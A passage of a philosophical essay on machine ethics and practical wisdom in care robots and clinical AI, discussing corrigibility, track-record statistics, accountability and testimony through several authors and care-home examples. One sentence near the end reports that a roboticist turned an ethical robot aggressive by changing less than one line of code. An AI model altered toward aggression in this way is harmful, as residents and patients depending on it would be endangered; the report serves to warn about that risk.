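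Brophy proposes ten criteria instead. One is moral concordance, meaning that a system's behaviour agrees with widely accepted moral principles. Another is corrigibility, meaning that people can correct the system when it goes wrong. A third is moral imagination, the capacity to overcome the prejudices in its training data. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery although he was raised to believe it is wrong. A system trained on texts from that period might condemn Huck, but Brophy wants one that would support him.

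Most of Huck's neighbours would have called the system faulty for supporting him, and would have corrected it. Brophy could answer that slavery violated wider human principles, but that is easier to see now than it was then. A system that satisfies all ten criteria in ordinary cases still has to decide when to follow accepted opinion and when to resist it, which is a large part of practical wisdom.

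*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate defences of machine ethics by several researchers in the field. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson write that they require only ethical behaviour from a machine, though this means more than avoiding harm. For example, a robot minding a small boy should push him over if that stops him running in front of a car. They would rather robots had no emotions, because people carried away by emotion often behave badly, but they think a robot must recognise the emotions of the people around it. They even think it is good that nobody can blame a machine, because the blame then falls on the people who designed and built it.

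### Cases nobody foresaw

The manager can observe only how a machine has behaved so far. Suppose a hospital has watched one handle ten thousand difficult conversations without a serious mistake. If its true rate of serious mistakes were 3 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the record rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. With a million conversations a month, that would still allow 300 serious mistakes. The calculation also assumes that future conversations will be like past ones, so it gives no limit for kinds of cases that never came up.

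Suppose a machine answers the bells in a care home. It has learned that residents who ring and then say nothing have nearly always leaned on the button by accident, so it cancels those calls. One night a woman rings after a stroke has left her unable to speak, and the machine cancels her call. A care assistant who knows what the bell is for would have gone to check on her, even though the assistant and the machine might have had equally good records until then.

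Someone who cares only about behaviour therefore has reason to care what it depends on. Haas, May and their co-authors, quoted in UAB Reporter, write that proof of moral competence, rather than good answers alone, "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". They are concerned about decisions such as how to allocate organs for transplant, where a system that had learned the wrong pattern could do great harm before anyone noticed.

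But the machine could have answered the bell properly without a childhood or feelings. It needed to treat silence as a possible sign of trouble, because people ring when they are in trouble. The abilities Hills describes, which include applying a reason to a similar case, would have been enough. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) similarly counts forming rules, checking them for consistency and generalising from them as real moral reasoning, even if the reasoner has no experiences. It does not claim to prove that AI can be moral without consciousness. Reliable behaviour in new cases therefore seems to require some of a wise person's abilities, but nobody has shown that it requires the life experience through which a wise person gained them.

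Even a machine with a modest job needs some judgement about the limits of that job, though a cautious designer might try to keep it away from new cases. The Andersons think no machine should act alone where people disagree about what is right. They have been developing a robot that reminds elderly people to take their medicine, and weighs duties such as respecting their choices, following the doctor's instructions and keeping its own battery charged. When a man refuses a pill, most people would agree that the robot should try again later and then tell the doctor. If he is refusing because he wants to die, people no longer agree, and the robot has to recognise that an easy case has become a hard one.

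### Artificial phronesis

The bell-answering machine lacks what the philosopher John Sullins calls artificial phronesis. In *Artificial Phronēsis*, Sullins (2020) describes this as a functional equivalent of practical wisdom that would let a designed system deal ethically with people and other machines, even in novel situations that call for creative solutions. He does not try to reproduce how wisdom works in the human brain. He claims that a machine would need artificial phronesis to be a moral agent on a par with people. He leaves open whether any machine will achieve it, and expects real systems to fall far short for the foreseeable future.

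In *Artificial Phronesis and the Social Robot*, Sullins thinks it is very difficult to give robots phronesis, or practical wisdom, because past cases never fully settle a new one. A person meets any real situation of consequence only once, he writes, while a social robot has only its programming and machine learning to go on. If phronesis can't be programmed or learned simply from past experience, he thinks robots will never have meaningful relationships with people. He looks for a solution in the work of John Dewey, who tried to explain phronesis as part of nature. If Dewey was right, other kinds of agent might have it too.

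This difficulty is also a problem for the argument from experience. The sister had never advised a brother who was about to resign and live by his songs. If her past experience was not enough for her to know what to do, she also needed an ability to judge a new case from old ones, and the same question arises about her as about the robot. Experience, in the sense of practice, may have trained that ability, but a list of her experiences would not include it.

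In *Artificial Phronēsis as a Regulative Ideal in Robot Ethics* (2016), another philosopher, Shannon Vallor, argues that artificial phronesis is useful even if nobody builds it. She compares trying to build it to requiring an automated legal aid program to have the wisdom of a Supreme Court justice. AlphaGo, which had just beaten a champion at Go, impressed her as a strategist, but it had no grasp of the world outside the board. She still recommends keeping phronesis as an ideal for criticising more practical designs, because it counters rigid and oversimplified thinking.

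Suppose a team scores its medicine robot by how many pills the residents swallow. A colleague with Vallor's ideal of wisdom in mind will ask what the robot does about a woman who hides her pills because they make her sick. The team may not know how to build a robot that understands her, but it can stop counting every swallowed pill as a success and have the robot fetch a nurse after the second refusal. The ideal is useful here because it is so far out of reach that nobody can mistake the robot for wise. It would do harm if a company advertised the robot as wise, and Sullins himself warns of machines that only seem ethical.

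### Two kinds of "as if"

Some philosophers think robots may come to act as if they were wise but would still not be ethical agents. Gerdes, in *The Role of Phronēsis in Robot Ethics*, thinks designers might eventually build a virtuous robot with "as if" phronesis, by which she means awareness of its situation. In her view it would not be an ethical agent, because phronesis is presumably not computationally tractable, meaning that no computer could work it out with realistic time and memory. Bringsjord, who builds robots using formal logic, describes phronesis as holistic, affective, balanced and creative. He says that engineers like him cannot build a robot that has it but can build a "zombie" version, and that he has done so in his laboratory.

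These two claims have different consequences for the care home. If Gerdes is right that the computation is too hard, her robot must use shortcuts, and at some point it will probably do something that a wise person would not. The residents have good reason to find out where. A perfect zombie of the kind Véliz and Semler discuss would never act differently from a wise person, so its residents would be just as safe with it, though they might still mind that it was not conscious.

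Gerdes's reason may also apply to people, who decide what to do in seconds with brains of limited size. If phronesis is too hard to compute exactly, either people use shortcuts too or human thought is not computation. A critic who holds the second view needs a separate argument for it.

### Virtues of a different kind

Perhaps designers should not try to copy human wisdom at all. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* (Dorobantu, 2024) argues that even if an AI became conscious and could choose freely, its virtues would be unlike ours. It might remember everything and have full access to its own workings, whereas people forget most of what happens to them and only partly understand themselves. It would not have evolved, so it might have no hunger and no wish for children. Even when it did something that looked generous, its motive would probably be strange to us.

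He mentions existing technology that can detect people's breathing and heart rate from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. A robot with this sense would know that a visitor was frightened as soon as she arrived. People seldom have such knowledge, so they seldom need a virtue for handling it, but the robot would need unusual discretion, whether or not it is conscious.

Other human virtues might be unnecessary for a machine. *Why teach virtue to a robot* (2026), a post on a philosophy blog, argues that people need qualities such as zest and mindfulness to be happy, whereas an AI needs only the virtues that make it good to others, such as honesty and generosity. Alejandro Rosas, another contributor to Poulsen and colleagues, says that biology gives people both a bias towards themselves and a capacity for impartial morality, and that designers should build only the second into machines. A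 robot can kindly answer a confused man's question for the fortieth time with no irritation to overcome, though it seems odd to call this patience.

If Dorobantu is right, showing that a conscious machine differs from a wise human would not prove that it lacks wisdom. But that difference would be less of an excuse in a care home, where the needs are human. Even if its own virtues are alien, a machine working there has to know, for example, that an old man may refuse his lunch out of shame.

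### Who stands behind the words?

The manager has to know what the machine will do, and also what she may do because of what it tells her. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's outputs justify a belief or an action only if some person accepts responsibility for them. They take their main idea from the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to give reasons if asked and to act accordingly. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of leaving has not really asserted it. Sparrow and Flenady add the common view that nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, and conclude that a machine cannot assert anything and so cannot give testimony.

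Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, a listener can infer that something red is nearby, as he could from a light meter. But he is relying on his own judgement about the parrot, so he cannot blame the bird if he is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this with computers because somebody, such as the manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for the machine already.

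Their claim that unvouched outputs give no reason for belief seems too strong, since smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire and nobody vouches for smoke. They would reply that the person who draws the inference is responsible for it. That is a heavy responsibility for moral advice, because the advice is hard to check. A listener can check the parrot's report by looking at what it saw, but no instrument can independently show whether it would be right to end a patient's treatment. Anyone who vouches for a machine's moral verdicts therefore has to judge many of them herself.

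The argument also assumes that machines are not responsible agents, so it cannot be used to support that claim. If Semler is right that an unconscious machine could be a responsible agent, that machine could also testify. But most people on both sides accept the assumption for present systems.

A verdict is different from the reasons offered for it. If a machine tells a doctor only that she should stop treatment, she has no justification until somebody vouches for it. If it reminds her that the patient refused the same treatment in March, she can look up the record, see why it matters and act on it as her own reason. Brophy relies on a similar idea when he defends "sound confabulation", a good argument for a decision that may not be what caused the machine to make it. Such an argument can justify the decision to anyone who examines it, but it is poor evidence of what the machine will do next,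 so it is less useful for finding faults than he suggests.

Sparrow and Flenady think a person can vouch for a machine without understanding its inner workings. It may be enough that she has a record of sound judgement and has seen the machine work reliably over time, and that the wider community accepts her as qualified. The community can later change its mind, as judges can overturn a precedent. But reliability is not always enough. If the police use a program's predictions to justify arresting members of a minority they have long treated unfairly, people outside the police may reasonably object even if the predictions are accurate.

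Naming a responsible person can be unfair. A nurse who must approve 200 of a machine's recommendations in an eight-hour shift has at most two and a half minutes for each. When one of them harms a patient, her signature will be on it, though she had no real chance to check it. Debates about autonomous weapons raise the same problem. Sparrow and Flenady note that a machine that only lists targets is no less troubling than one that fires, if soldiers routinely attack whatever it lists.

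### Advising a family

What a machine should do depends partly on its job. Erica Neely, also writing in Poulsen and colleagues, considers an elderly man who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. If he has agreed to have the robot look after his health, it should probably refuse. If he bought it to fetch things he can no longer reach, it should bring the wine. In palliative care, where the aim is to keep a dying person comfortable, the harm to his health would hardly matter. Because care involves much more than health, Neely thinks a care robot may need some moral judgement of its own.

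End-of-life care also involves very different jobs. Suppose an 84-year-old woman with advanced dementia has severe pneumonia, and her doctor asks her two daughters whether she would have wanted a ventilator.

| Task | What it mainly needs | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a ventilator does, as often as the daughters ask | Accuracy and clear language | A machine, if the hospital has checked its explanations |
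| Estimating her chance of survival | Accuracy | A machine, if a doctor vouches for the estimate |
| Finding what she once said or wrote about such treatment | Accuracy and thoroughness | A machine, if the daughters can read the originals |
| Noticing that one daughter has stopped speaking | Moral perception | Someone in the room, perhaps with a machine's help |
| Recommending what to do | Judgement, and someone to answer for it | The doctor, who may use considerations a machine has raised |
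| Making the decision and answering for it afterwards | Someone accountable | The doctor and the family, as the law provides |

The first three tasks have results that people can check. If a machine estimates that each of a hundred similar patients has a 20 per cent chance of survival, about twenty should survive, and the hospital can count how many do. It would be foolish to prefer a wise doctor's guess to a more accurate estimate because the doctor has had a richer life.

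Counting survivors would not show whether the doctor was right to advise against the ventilator. Six months later, the younger daughter may ask him why he did. She may want to hear the medical reasons again, and a machine could give her those. But she may also want to know whether he had really thought about her mother, and to get an apology if he had not. That requires someone who made the recommendation and can be sorry for it. Life history matters here even if it did not improve the advice.

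Accountability does not make advice good, however. A doctor who signs whatever the machine suggests is accountable for the advice but does nothing to improve it. The fourth task may suffer most when the work is divided, because it belongs to nobody in particular. Even if the machine explains and the doctor recommends as planned, the silent daughter may agree to something she has not understood.

### Better than the people available

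The comparison so far has been with a wise and attentive person, but on Sunday night the alternative to a machine may be one exhausted carer for thirty residents. The Andersons point to the shortage of carers and argue that it is better to build machines for such work than to leave it undone, as long as the machines do it ethically. They also think people are far from ideal moral reasoners, because they evolved to favour themselves and their own group, and that well-behaved machines might set them a good example. A resident who has waited an hour in wet sheets would find a robot's lack of firm character a poor reason for not sending it to help.

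Care homes do not require the people they hire to have phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom. This is a strong objection to keeping machines out of care work until they are wise. If a machine comes when residents call, never mocks them and reports its mistakes, excluding it for lacking wisdom would deprive residents of its help over a philosophical distinction.

But the comparison has to cover more than average performance. Suppose human carers and the bell-answering machine each mishandle one call in a hundred. The carers' mistakes are scattered, so a woman who cannot speak will usually get help. If the machine's mistakes consist of failing on every silent call, she will never get help, and neither will anyone like her in other homes that use the same software. Deliberate damage can also spread through shared software. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who is sceptical about putting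 ethical robots to use, reports that he and a colleague made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code.

The shortage of carers also depends partly on what people are willing to pay for. A home that buys machines because it cannot find carers may later stop looking for carers. That risk is a reason to watch what homes do with the money they save, and perhaps to require a minimum number of human staff, but it is a weak reason to leave this year's residents waiting.

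Machines could also affect how the remaining staff learn. Some critics fear that people who leave moral decisions to machines will lose the skill of making them. Adam Poulsen compares this with Socrates' fear that writing would ruin people's memories, and replies that people will go on dealing with one another whatever machines do. That may be enough to preserve ordinary kindness, but talking to a family about a dying parent is a more specialised skill. Doctors learn it largely by practice, beginning with easier conversations. A hospital that gives the easier conversations to a machine will need another way to prepare its doctors for the hard ones.
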